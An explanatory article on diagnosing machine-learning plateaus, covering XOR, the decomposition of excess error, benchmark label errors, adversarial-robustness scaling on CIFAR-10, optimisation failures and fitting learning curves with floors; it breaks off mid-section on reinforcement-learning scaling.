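# Telling a capacity plateau from a wrong-representation plateau in machine learning and alignment research

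## What a plateau is and what can cause one

In machine learning, a plateau is a period in which adding data, computing power, model size or effort brings little or no measured improvement. Research programmes can also stall, including those in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some plateaus end when a team puts more resources into its existing approach, while others last until the team changes how it represents the problem. The two kinds can look the same for a long time, even though they call for opposite decisions.

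The exclusive-or function, XOR, is about the smallest problem that shows the difference. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and returns 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. To compute XOR, it would have to satisfy one condition for each of the four possible inputs: b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, which contradicts the last condition. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives this proof of a result that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969. The proof does not depend on the number of training examples, so collecting more of them cannot help.

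How badly a linear classifier does on XOR depends on the metric. The best straight line gets three of the four points right, so accuracy can reach 75%. But *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville (2016), shows that a linear model that minimises squared error has both weights at zero and outputs 0.5 everywhere. In *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026) tested classifiers on noisy points scattered around the four corners. With 100 points per corner, logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) scored 71% on test data, but its test loss was 0.696, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a model that always answers "50%". Someone watching only accuracy might have taken it for a half-trained model, when it had learned nothing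 useful. Increasing the data from 25 to 500 points per corner barely changed its accuracy. A neural network with 17 parameters classified every test point correctly.

If the classifier also receives the product x₁x₂ as an input, a linear rule is enough, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals XOR at all four points. Recoding the inputs and the answer as −1 and +1 shows why the product is needed. XOR then equals −x₁x₂, while a linear model without the product can only combine a constant, x₁ and x₂. Each of these, multiplied by x₁x₂, averages to zero over the four points, so least squares gives them all zero weight and predicts the average answer at every point.

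### Learning curves, capacity and representation

A learning curve plots performance against data, compute, model size or training time, though usage varies. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) uses the term only for performance on unseen data plotted against the number of training examples. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) also includes curves over training time, and says the plateau begins once the curve is within a small chosen distance of its final value. It adds that a curve can have intermediate plateaus, which are flat stretches followed by further improvement.

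Whether a curve looks flat also depends on how finely it is measured. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) places the plateau at the largest budget that still brings a statistically significant gain. For the language model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, that was a context of 112,000 tokens (word fragments), among tested budgets from 64,000 to 128,000. Testing budgets at different intervals could give a different figure, and so could testing more tasks, since a sample of 189 can miss a small gain.

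Capacity means the parameters, data, compute or researcher effort available to an approach while its form stays fixed. Representation means that form, including the input features, the family of models a team allows and, for a research programme, the concepts it works with. A stall is a capacity plateau if a feasible increase in capacity would end it, and a wrong-representation plateau if no feasible increase would end it while the representation stays the same. Logistic regression on XOR is on a wrong-representation plateau, and adding the product of the two inputs as a feature changes its representation.

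### Where the remaining error comes from

"Too little capacity" and "wrong representation" are verdicts about the source of the remaining error, and learning theory has a standard way of dividing that error up. Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four predictors. Let f\* be the best predictor anyone could build from the given inputs, and f_F the best one inside the family F that the team allows. Let f_n be the member of F with the lowest error on n training examples, and g_n the one that training actually returns, which may fall short of f_n. Writing E(f) for the expected error of f on new cases, the excess error of the trained model is

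E(g_n) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(g_n) − E(f_n)],

averaged over possible training sets. The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. For a linear model on XOR under squared error, approximation accounts for all of it: the model outputs 0.5, misses by 0.5 each time, and keeps a mean squared error of 0.25 however good the data and the training.

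The error a team measures also depends on irreducible error and measurement error, which are not part of this sum. Irreducible error is E(f\*), the error left to the best possible predictor because the inputs do not fully determine the answer. Measurement error comes from the test. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) adds a term for it when fitting benchmark scores, because mislabelled or ambiguous questions can make scores level off below 100%. If a fraction m of the labels in a two-class test are wrong at random, a model with true error e has a measured error of e + m − 2em rather than e + m. A perfect model therefore has a measured error of m.

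| Error | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | No model in the family matches the target | A larger or different family; new features computed from the same inputs |
| Estimation | Too few examples to pick out the best model in the family | More data; a smaller family |
| Optimisation | Training stops short of the best fit | Longer training; a better training method |
| Irreducible | The inputs do not determine the answer | Inputs that carry more information |
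| Measurement | The test contains wrong or ambiguous items | Repairing the test |

A remedy for one kind of error can worsen another. Bottou and Bousquet note that a larger family lowers approximation error but raises estimation error and computing time, so a bigger model can score worse when data is short. Stopping the optimiser early raises optimisation error but frees time to process more examples, which can help a team short of compute but not one short of data. They say least about approximation error, the term that matters most for representation. After defining it, they hold the family fixed for the rest of the analysis because treating it properly would mean taking on feature selection, which they call thorny.

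Adding a feature can reduce either approximation error or irreducible error. The product x₁x₂ adds no information beyond x₁ and x₂, but it removes approximation error. If the classifier received only x₁, both XOR labels would be equally likely given the input, so no model could beat 50% accuracy, and supplying x₂ would remove irreducible error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly splits a language model's irreducible loss into a part that extra context can lower and a part that it cannot. Mohr and van Rijn advise a team already close to the noise level of its data to look for new features, since more examples of the same kind would help little.

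That advice depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. Chemists who predict solubility, the amount of a substance that dissolves in a given solvent, had long cited a disagreement of 0.6 to 0.8 log units between laboratories as the limit on accuracy. *SC3* (Ramani, Arora et al., 2026) recomputed this disagreement from 481 substance–solvent pairs with independent measurements and found an average of 0.106. The best of the paper's 31 models had an error of about 0.56, which would leave no room for improvement under the old limit but is about five times the new one.

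### Impossible, unaffordable and affordable goals

Many learning curves follow, at least roughly, a power law with a floor:

E(n) = E_floor + a·n^(−b)

E(n) is the error after spending an amount n of some resource, and E_floor is the error that the curve approaches as n grows without limit. The constant a is the height of the curve above the floor at n = 1. The scaling exponent b sets how fast this gap closes. Multiplying n by ten divides the gap by 10^b. Mohr and van Rijn call this power law by far the most prominent model of learning curves. Viering and Loog reviewed the evidence on curve shapes and found that no single formula fits all of them, so the power law is a working assumption that a team has to check against its own data.

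The formula separates three situations that people run together when they say an approach "cannot reach the goal". Solving it for n gives the amount needed to bring the error down to a target E_goal:

n = (a / (E_goal − E_floor))^(1/b), provided that E_goal lies above E_floor.

In an invented case, n is measured in thousands of examples, a = 0.4 and the error floor is 5%. A goal of 4% is impossible at any n. To reach 10%, the gap above the floor has to shrink from 0.4 to 0.05, a factor of eight. With b = 0.25 that takes 8⁴ thousand examples, about four million, which many teams could afford. With b = 0.1 it takes 8¹⁰ thousand, about a trillion, which is out of reach in practice even though the goal is above the floor. For a team with a finite budget, the impossible goal and the unaffordable one both mean a wrong-representation plateau, but cheaper data or compute can bring only the unaffordable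 goal within reach.

A larger version of XOR shows how much representation can change the number of examples a learner needs. The learner gets d inputs, and the answer depends on the product of just two of them, which it must identify. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024), a neural network trained so gently that its internal features hardly move from their random starting values needs on the order of d² examples. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that an ordinary two-layer network whose features do move needs only about d, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs, and ignoring constants, the first network needs a hundred million examples and the second needs ten thousand. The fixed features can express the answer, but proving this would not help a team with only a million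 examples learn it.

### What the verdict holds fixed

Every claim that an approach has hit its limit depends on what the claimant holds fixed. XOR is again an example. With the S-shaped units that Seilkhan and Taizhanov used, a network with one hidden unit (an intermediate value between input and output) still divides the plane with a straight line and fails, while two hidden units are enough. With the same models and data, the one-unit failure is a wrong-representation plateau if the team is committed to one unit, but a capacity plateau if the team lets the width vary, because it can then add the second unit. So a team has to write down what counts as "the approach" before it asks whether the approach is exhausted.

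The same condition applies to floors fitted to large models. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models of different sizes, all trained on one stream of 131 billion tokens, and fits a floor of 0.4366 to their validation loss. It carefully interprets this floor as the limit for that fixed data, since the floor includes estimation error from the finite stream. Five points are still little evidence for a limit at infinite size, and under the formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), loss eventually gets worse when a model grows without limit on fixed data. The floor also depends on the training recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) held the data constant and found that averaging the outputs of many separately trained models led to a lower floor than enlarging a single model did.

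In the solubility study, Ramani and colleagues trained models on seven increasing fractions of their data and fitted the curve above. The fitted floors were 0.28 to 0.77 log units above the measurement noise, and they concluded that the problem was representation rather than a lack of data. They then pretrained one of the networks, without changing its form, on about a million computed solvation energies, a related quantity from quantum chemistry. Its error fell in 17 of 18 comparisons. It fell in all nine with measurements at many temperatures and in eight of the nine with the temperature fixed at 298 kelvin. So the fitted floor was good evidence that more solubility measurements would not close the gap, but weaker evidence about what the network could do with other kinds of data.

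*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) argues that a scaling "wall" is specific to a task, learning system, resource and range of budgets. In Wang's mathematical model, the target is a sum of independent components. The components the system cannot learn set the floor on the loss, and those it can learn but has not yet learned make up the rest. Over a short range of budgets, a component that the system will learn late looks just like one it will never learn. This is the basic difficulty in interpreting any plateau, and the shape of the curve seldom distinguishes the two cases without an experiment that changes something in the setup.

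### The cost of each mistake

A team can mistake a capacity plateau for a wrong-representation plateau and abandon a sound approach. The standard example comes from XOR. Minsky and Papert's result concerned single-layer networks, and adding one hidden layer removes the obstacle. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, holds that the result nonetheless helped to trigger a period of reduced funding and interest in neural networks from roughly 1969 to 1986. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue, probably rightly, that the theorems did not cause the decline by themselves, and that economics, hardware and the sociology of the field also contributed. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the course, points out that multilayer networks could represent XOR in 1969, but nobody had a broadly effective way to train them. Those networks were limited by optimisation, which a proof about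 what one layer can represent did not address.

The opposite mistake is to treat a wrong representation as a shortage of capacity and keep adding resources. In solubility prediction this wastes laboratory time, since a single measurement can take days. If Ramani and colleagues' fits hold, a programme that only gathered more of the same measurements would keep improving its models slightly but never bring them near the noise limit, and each small gain would look like a reason to continue.

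The errors also differ in how easily a team discovers them. A team that keeps scaling a hopeless approach keeps getting results, and enough flat results will eventually persuade most people that the approach doesn't work. If the team abandons a sound approach, it stops collecting evidence about it, so the mistake can last until someone outside the consensus tries again.

A team should first check the test and the training run, because a fault in either can look like any of the other causes. If both are sound, the team should fit the learning curve to judge whether the goal lies above the floor and what reaching it would take, then check whether the representation can express the answer. Finally, it should run experiments that remove or replace one part of the system at a time to find which part sets the limit.

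## Ruling out faults in the test and in the training

A faulty test or a faulty training run can produce a flat curve that more data or parameters may not move. Either fault also makes the later steps of the diagnosis unreliable. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, even a perfect model will show a 5% error, and a team that fits a learning curve to such scores may blame its approach for an error floor caused by the wrong labels. Checking for these faults takes little work compared with building a new architecture or collecting ten times the data, and the test comes first because the team uses its score to judge everything else.

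### Wrong labels and ambiguous items

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the dictionary meaning of a word in context, for example deciding whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. For years the best English systems scored between about 79% and 83%, and researchers competed on architecture because they trusted the test's labels. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, took a test that earlier researchers had already corrected and had three lexicographers review the items that a panel of models found suspicious. The lexicographers changed another 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items. One of the paper's models scores 83.6% on the original test, 87.4% on the earlier correction and 90.5% on the new one. The three versions don't contain the same items, so the better labels may not account for the whole rise.

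Wrong labels in the training data had also lowered the systems' scores. Philippov and colleagues used frontier language models to relabel the standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems without changing their design. Scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. This is stronger evidence than the scores on the corrected test, which may overstate the models' accuracy somewhat. A review that starts from items where models disagree with the label will miss wrong labels that the models also predict.

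Correcting labels cannot fix every test item, because some items have no right answer. The three lexicographers' agreement on the hard items was only 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging closely related word senses raised both human agreement and model accuracy, so part of the remaining error came from distinctions that experts do not draw reliably either.

The share of a plateau that comes from bad labels varies widely between tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a manual check of every error that leading models made on a set of popular benchmarks. Cleaning one benchmark cut the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9, while cleaning another cut it only from 16.6 to 15.0. A second benchmark is not always an independent check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes in GSM8K, a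 set of school mathematics problems, into later benchmarks that reuse its questions.

A team can estimate the ceiling of its own test by checking a modest sample of the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, records two verdicts for every clip. One person listened to 197 clips and found the label right in 99.3% of cases where the verdicts agreed and 93.5% where they differed. The verdicts agree on 62.3% of the test, so the overall label accuracy is 0.623 × 99.3 + 0.377 × 93.5, or about 97.1%. The best model scores 86.13%, which leaves about 11 points that label errors cannot explain. The listener was wrong on at least three clips, which hardly matters with a gap this wide but would matter a great deal for a model at 96%.

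### Tests that no longer separate the best models

Scores can also bunch together because a test has stopped distinguishing between good models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and judged nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is only stagnant, and a better method could still score higher. Their index cannot distinguish these cases because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. Word sense disambiguation could have looked saturated at 83%. A team therefore needs a separate estimate of the ceiling, such as the one from repeat labels.

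The gap between two scores has to be judged against its standard error. For a score s on n items, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). Suppose the best model scores 90% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and a significant gap must exceed 1.96 times that, or 2.7 points, so the two-point gap is not significant. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that huge benchmarks don't dominate their comparison. This treats the 1,000 questions as about 32 and raises the threshold to 15 points. On their saturation scale from 0 to 1, this example gets 0.94 with the square root and 0.13 with the real count. Switching to the real count barely changes their ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation band, so the "nearly half" figure depends heavily on that choice. A team studying its own plateau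 should use the real number of items and compare models question by question.

### A worked case: robustness to adversarial images

An adversarial image is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. The most studied test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. By early 2024 the best networks classified nearly all the unaltered pictures correctly, but the record for robust accuracy, the share a network still gets right under attack, was 71%.

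Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether scale would close the gap. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and attacked the images during training so that the networks would learn to resist. To the results they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

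where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of images. This is the power law with a floor, extended to two resources, and they let E and B vary with the realism of the images. For perfectly realistic images and unlimited scale, the fit puts robust accuracy at about 90%.

The fit also showed that earlier teams had divided their compute badly between model size and training images. An earlier leading network with 267 million parameters reached 70.69%, while a network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%. Training with more compute then produced a new record of 73.71%.

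A limit near 90% might come from the networks or from the test. To check, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. If people recognised all of the other 7,371, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, very close to the fitted limit. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like another class. The raters did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so the attack, and not just the low resolution, caused much of their difficulty.

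The two figures are strikingly close, but both are uncertain. Three raters from the research team are a small sample, and the assumption about the other 7,371 images makes 90.46% an upper bound. The benchmark also attacks each network separately, so a different network would be tested on different images and might have a different ceiling.

The study found a measurement ceiling, but that ceiling did not hold the network at 74%. The invalid images account for 28% of its errors. Without them, the network scores 79.49% and people score up to 96.46%, a 17-point gap that bad test images can't explain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy by scale would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what they used to train their record network. Human accuracy lies almost on the fitted limit, and under a power law the compute required grows without bound as the goal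 approaches the limit, so a small error in either figure could change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Still, the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for the goal to be feasible. With this kind of network and training held fixed, the stall was a wrong-representation plateau.

Progress since then has been slight. The public leaderboard RobustBench still ranks the 73.71% network first. An add-on called MeanSparse seemed to lift that network to 75.28%, until a stronger attack cut the figure to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still quotes the uncorrected 75.28%. A weak attack makes a method look better than it is, the opposite effect to that of wrong labels. The highest figure outside the leaderboard is 74.97%, which *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported for a different architecture.

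*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives further reason to think that the networks are at fault and not just the test. It estimates the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. The dimension was about 3,060 (out of a possible 3,072) for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of the class. Across 18 networks, those with lower dimension tended to be more robust. This correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, but the gap between 250 and 10 does show how far even the best networks remain from human perception.

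### When training misses a solution that exists

If the test is sound, the next thing to check is the training run. A high error on new data can have many causes, but the error on the training data helps narrow them down. If a larger model can express every solution that a smaller one can, it should be able to reach a training error at least as low. If its training error is higher, training has failed to find a solution that the model could express. A shortage of data cannot explain this, because a smaller training set is easier to fit.

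*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network had a higher validation error, 28.54% against 27.94%, and its training error was also higher throughout the run. A deeper network can always match a shallower one if it copies the shallower network's layers and its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training failed to find that solution or one as good.

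The remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output, so that a group that used to compute F(x) computes F(x) + x. The group can then pass its input through unchanged by setting F to zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce the input with F alone. These residual connections added no parameters in this comparison. The 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, from 27.94% to 27.88%. The plain 34-layer network could already express a better solution than the one it learned, so its plateau was an optimisation failure, even though the fix could be mistaken for a better representation.

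By contrast, a 1,202-layer residual network in the same paper trained successfully on CIFAR-10, with a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 6.43% of a 110-layer network. He and colleagues blamed overfitting, a case of estimation error, because the network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 images.

Adding width can cause the same trouble as adding depth. Dauphin and Bengio (2013), in *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and increased the layer from 1,000 to 15,000 units. Training error kept falling, so the curve alone did not reveal a problem. They then counted how many training errors each added unit removed. A unit that only recognised one misclassified picture would remove at least one error, but beyond 5,000 units, each added unit removed fewer than one on average. They concluded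 that gradient descent was failing to use the added capacity. The evidence is weaker than in the residual-network study because they tried only two starting learning rates, stopped after 300 passes through the data and did not prove that a single unit can pick out a single picture.

In both studies, the argument depends on a better solution that the researchers could describe, because high training error alone does not show that training is at fault. A linear classifier on XOR also has high training error, but the cause is the representation, since no better linear solution exists. Regularisation can also raise training error because it deliberately makes the training data harder to fit, so the two models should be compared with the same regularisation or with none.

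### Flat stretches that end by themselves

Some plateaus come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, so its direction is partly noise, and with a fixed learning rate the weights keep jittering around a good solution. Suppose a single weight w has loss ½hw² near the minimum, where h is the curvature, and its gradient noise has variance σ². For a small learning rate η, the average loss levels off at about ησ²/4 above the minimum, however long training continues. This excess is proportional to η, so a learning rate ten times smaller reduces it by a factor of ten.

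This explains why He and colleagues, training on ImageNet, started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten each time the error stopped falling. A team can test whether the rate is causing a plateau by copying the stalled run and continuing the copy at a tenth of the rate. If the error then falls, the old level was not the model's limit, though the new level may not be either. Two models should also be compared at the end of their schedules, because partway through, the one whose rate has already dropped will look better.

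A network can also learn for a long time before its score improves. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, which extends the larger version of XOR from two relevant inputs to k out of n. Partial knowledge of the relevant inputs doesn't improve the score, because the product of any other set of inputs has zero correlation with the answer, even if that set differs from the correct one by only one input. In most of their networks, the error stayed near chance for most of the run and then fell abruptly to zero.

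Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did, so the networks were not finding the solution by chance. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is slightly larger on the relevant inputs than on the others. In the case they analysed, with k relevant inputs out of n, the difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), or around 1/50 for three relevant inputs out of 50. Training slowly amplifies this difference. The researchers detected this by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew during the plateau and behaved differently when the labels were pure noise.

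Networks trained on a small fixed dataset can show a related delay called grokking, in which they fit the training data early but start to do well on new data only much later. Low training error with higher test error, as in the 1,202-layer network, usually means overfitting, but in a few settings the gap is temporary.

These results give a team a reason to be patient only when it has some other sign of progress. Barak and colleagues knew the right answer and had a theory about which quantity to watch, and few real projects have either. The wait can also become too long to be practical. There are 19,600 ways to choose three inputs out of 50 and about ten billion ways to choose ten, and the training time for gradient descent grows similarly. A network that can represent a ten-input parity may therefore never learn it in any realistic amount of training time. A moderately longer run does not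 settle the matter either. He and colleagues tripled the training of their plain networks without benefit, but they suspected that such networks converge exponentially slowly, in which case tripling would have revealed little.

### A checklist

| Check | Result if all is well | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel a sample of test items, or have people take the test | People agree with the labels clearly more often than the model does | The test limits the score |
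| Compare the training error of a small and a large model | The large model's error is no higher | Optimisation failure |
| Continue a copy of the run at a tenth of the learning rate | Little or no further drop | The learning rate set the plateau |
| Train on a few dozen examples, without regularisation | Zero training error | A bug, contradictory labels or a model that cannot express the answer |
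| Train on a synthetic task with a known answer | Near-perfect accuracy on new examples | A bug or unsuitable settings |
| Retune the settings at each scale | The best values lie inside the range tested | The larger model is running on settings that suit the smaller one |

Fitting a tiny dataset catches faults that stop the network from learning, such as a layer that never updates. It won't catch labels paired with the wrong inputs, because a large network can memorise thirty wrong labels as easily as thirty right ones. The synthetic task can catch this fault, as long as the team runs it through the same code as the real data and scores the network on new examples.

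Sparse parity works well as the synthetic task because Barak and colleagues published results to compare against. They tried 15 network configurations on problems with up to 30 inputs, of which two to four were relevant. At the best of four learning rates, every configuration reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its 25 runs. One failed run therefore means little, since if each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance that all runs fail is about 11% for ten runs and 1% for twenty.

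Retuning takes the most resources of any check, and teams are most likely to skip it. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for new settings as their data grew, and used a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million images but 0.1 for 300 million. Retuning can matter even more when the architecture changes. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network built on the attention mechanism of language models, with the optimiser and learning rate that suited older networks, and it classified only 75.06% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With a different optimiser, Lion, the same network reached 94.35%, whereas the choice made almost no difference for an older network. They did not search for a better learning rate for the original optimiser, so the learning rate may explain part of the gap. But a team that had tried only the inherited settings would have rejected an architecture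 that went on to beat the older one. Less obvious settings can also cause stalls, and researchers have traced some to a numerical-precision fault in reinforcement learning and to mistuned regularisation in object detectors.

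## Fitting the learning curve to separate a ceiling from slow progress

Once a team has checked its test and its training run, it can ask whether more of the same would reach its goal. It can measure only part of the learning curve, and on that part slow progress and an approaching floor can look alike. A careful fit can often distinguish them, but careless fitting can give a precise-looking estimate of the floor when the data hardly constrain it.

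### Measuring and fitting the curve

The team first fixes its pipeline, which means the data source, input features, model family and training method. It still has to retune the settings at each size.

Next, the team chooses one resource to vary. Mohr and van Rijn point out that a curve over training time cannot substitute for one over the number of examples. A run that stops improving after many passes over the same examples might still improve with new ones.

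The training set sizes should span several factors of ten and grow by a constant factor. If each size is √10 (about 3.2) times the previous one and compute is proportional to size, all the smaller runs together use less than half as much compute as the largest. Each size also needs several runs on different random training sets, because one lucky or unlucky set can bend the curve.

The team then plots error against size with both axes logarithmic. A pure power law is then a straight line, and a floor makes the line flatten. On ordinary axes, every power law seems to level off. With an exponent of 0.2, for instance, going from 90,000 to 100,000 examples removes only 2% of the error, even without a floor.

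The last step is to fit two formulas to the points, one with a floor and one without. The formula with a floor has an extra parameter, so it always fits the measured points at least as well, and a closer fit is weak evidence for it. A better test is to leave out the largest runs, fit the rest, and see which formula better predicts the runs left out. Viering and Loog advise splitting a curve's points into training and test sets because a formula can overfit a learning curve as a model can overfit its data.

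A fitted floor also needs an error range. The bootstrap can provide one by drawing many random samples from the measured points, with replacement, and refitting the formula to each. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a well-known law to language models, with a loss floor of 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted that law to 240 points and used 4,000 bootstrap samples to measure the uncertainty. Of the five parameters, only the floor and the exponent for data differed significantly from the published values. Those two are among the parameters that matter most to a team deciding whether more data will help.

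*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) showed with its own fits that choices made during fitting can critically affect the final scaling law. It also surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omitted details needed to reproduce the fit.

### One set of points, three forecasts

Suppose a team measures errors of 0.206, 0.160 and 0.130 at 1,000, 3,162 and 10,000 examples. The points come from the curve

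E(n) = 0.08 + 2n^(−0.4),

but the team doesn't know that. It draws a pure power law through the two end points, and the line misses the middle one by only 0.004. An exponential curve with a floor, E_floor + a·e^(−bn), passes through all three points, as the true formula does.

| Formula | Floor | Error at 100,000 examples | Error at 1,000,000 examples | Examples needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
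| Pure power law | 0 | 0.082 | 0.052 | 38,000 |
| Power law with a floor (true) | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 100,000 |
| Exponential with a floor | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.129 | Impossible |

A goal of 10% is therefore easy, fairly hard or impossible to reach, depending on the formula, and three points aren't enough to choose between the formulas. The pure power law's miss of 0.004 is only weak evidence against it, because an error rate of 16% on a test of 10,000 items has a standard error of about 0.0037.

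The true formula is also fragile with so few points. When three sizes are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, the gap above the floor shrinks by the same factor at each step. So (E₁ − E_floor)(E₃ − E_floor) = (E₂ − E_floor)², which gives

E_floor = (E₁E₃ − E₂²) / (E₁ + E₃ − 2E₂).

This gives 0.080 with exact errors and 0.074 with errors rounded to three decimals. If the middle measurement is 0.002 too high, the estimate drops to 0.056, and if it is 0.002 too low, the estimate rises to 0.095.

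One more measurement, at 100,000 examples, resolves most of this. The true error there is 0.100, while the pure power law predicts 0.082 and the exponential predicts 0.129. On a test of 10,000 items, even the power law's smaller miss is about six standard errors. The estimate of the floor also becomes much more precise. If the team applies the formula to the errors at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, a mistake of 0.002 in the middle value still leaves the estimate between 0.075 and 0.084. Widening the range of training-set sizes helped far more here than a slightly more accurate test would have.

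### Two small chemistry datasets

Laboratories often have too few measurements for a learning curve to span even a factor of ten. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, faced this problem when they wanted to know whether a poor model needed more data or a better representation. They used two published materials datasets. One records how fast 99 polymers produce hydrogen from water under light. The other records how much ruthenium dissolves from 160 metal-oxide catalysts, a measure of their stability.

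They kept the input features fixed and averaged the predictions of three models built from decision trees. They trained on 15 to 75 polymers or 20 to 125 catalysts, repeated this over 20 random splits of the data, and scored the predictions by R². An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. To the mean scores they fitted

R²(N) = ceiling − gain · e^(−(N − N_min)/τ),

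where N_min is the smallest training size, "gain" is the total improvement from there to the ceiling, and τ sets how quickly the improvement is used up. Their index of saturation is the share of the fitted improvement that the model has already achieved at size N:

index(N) = 1 − e^(−(N − N_min)/τ).

| | Polymers | Catalyst stability |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted ceiling in R² (90% interval) | 0.220 (0.149 to 0.560) | −0.031 (−0.089 to 0.077) |
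| τ in records (90% interval) | 24.4 (14.2 to 128.2) | 15.0 (5.8 to 57.1) |
| Index at the largest size | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Forecast gain in R² from ten more records | 0.0079 | 0.00007 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the representation and model family limit the stability predictions, whereas more polymer data would still help. Both conclusions are quite uncertain because the intervals are wide. The range for τ gives a polymer index between 0.37 and 0.99, so the model may still have most of its improvement to make, or almost none. On the best estimate, even unlimited polymer data would raise R² by only about 0.02.

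The formula also makes a finding of saturation more likely, because an exponential levels off quickly. In the worked example, the exponential fit estimated a floor of 0.129 when the true floor was 0.080. The researchers also replaced each mean score with the highest mean reached up to that size, so one lucky early score would make the rest of the curve look flat.

The stability result has a further problem: its ceiling is about the score of guessing the average. The fitted curve starts near −0.18, so the fitted improvement only takes the model from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. Many learning curves begin with a flat stretch at this level. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes scaling curves that stay close to their initial performance before they start to follow a power law. The stability data don't rule out that the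 model is still in such a stretch.

Feng and colleagues warn that the fit describes only this pipeline and doesn't limit what other methods could do. Their full system, which chooses and combines up to 12 models, reached an R² of 0.724 on catalyst stability and 0.704 on the polymers. Both scores are far above the fitted ceilings, though the comparison isn't clean because the full system used different features and a different evaluation. But adding features from large pretrained models to the full system lowered its scores in all six combinations they tried. A team can use a saturated curve to decide when to stop collecting the same kind of record, but it still has to find out which change of representation would help.

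### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Language models offer much longer curves. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to problems, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used for training) studying how this process levels off. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

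R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

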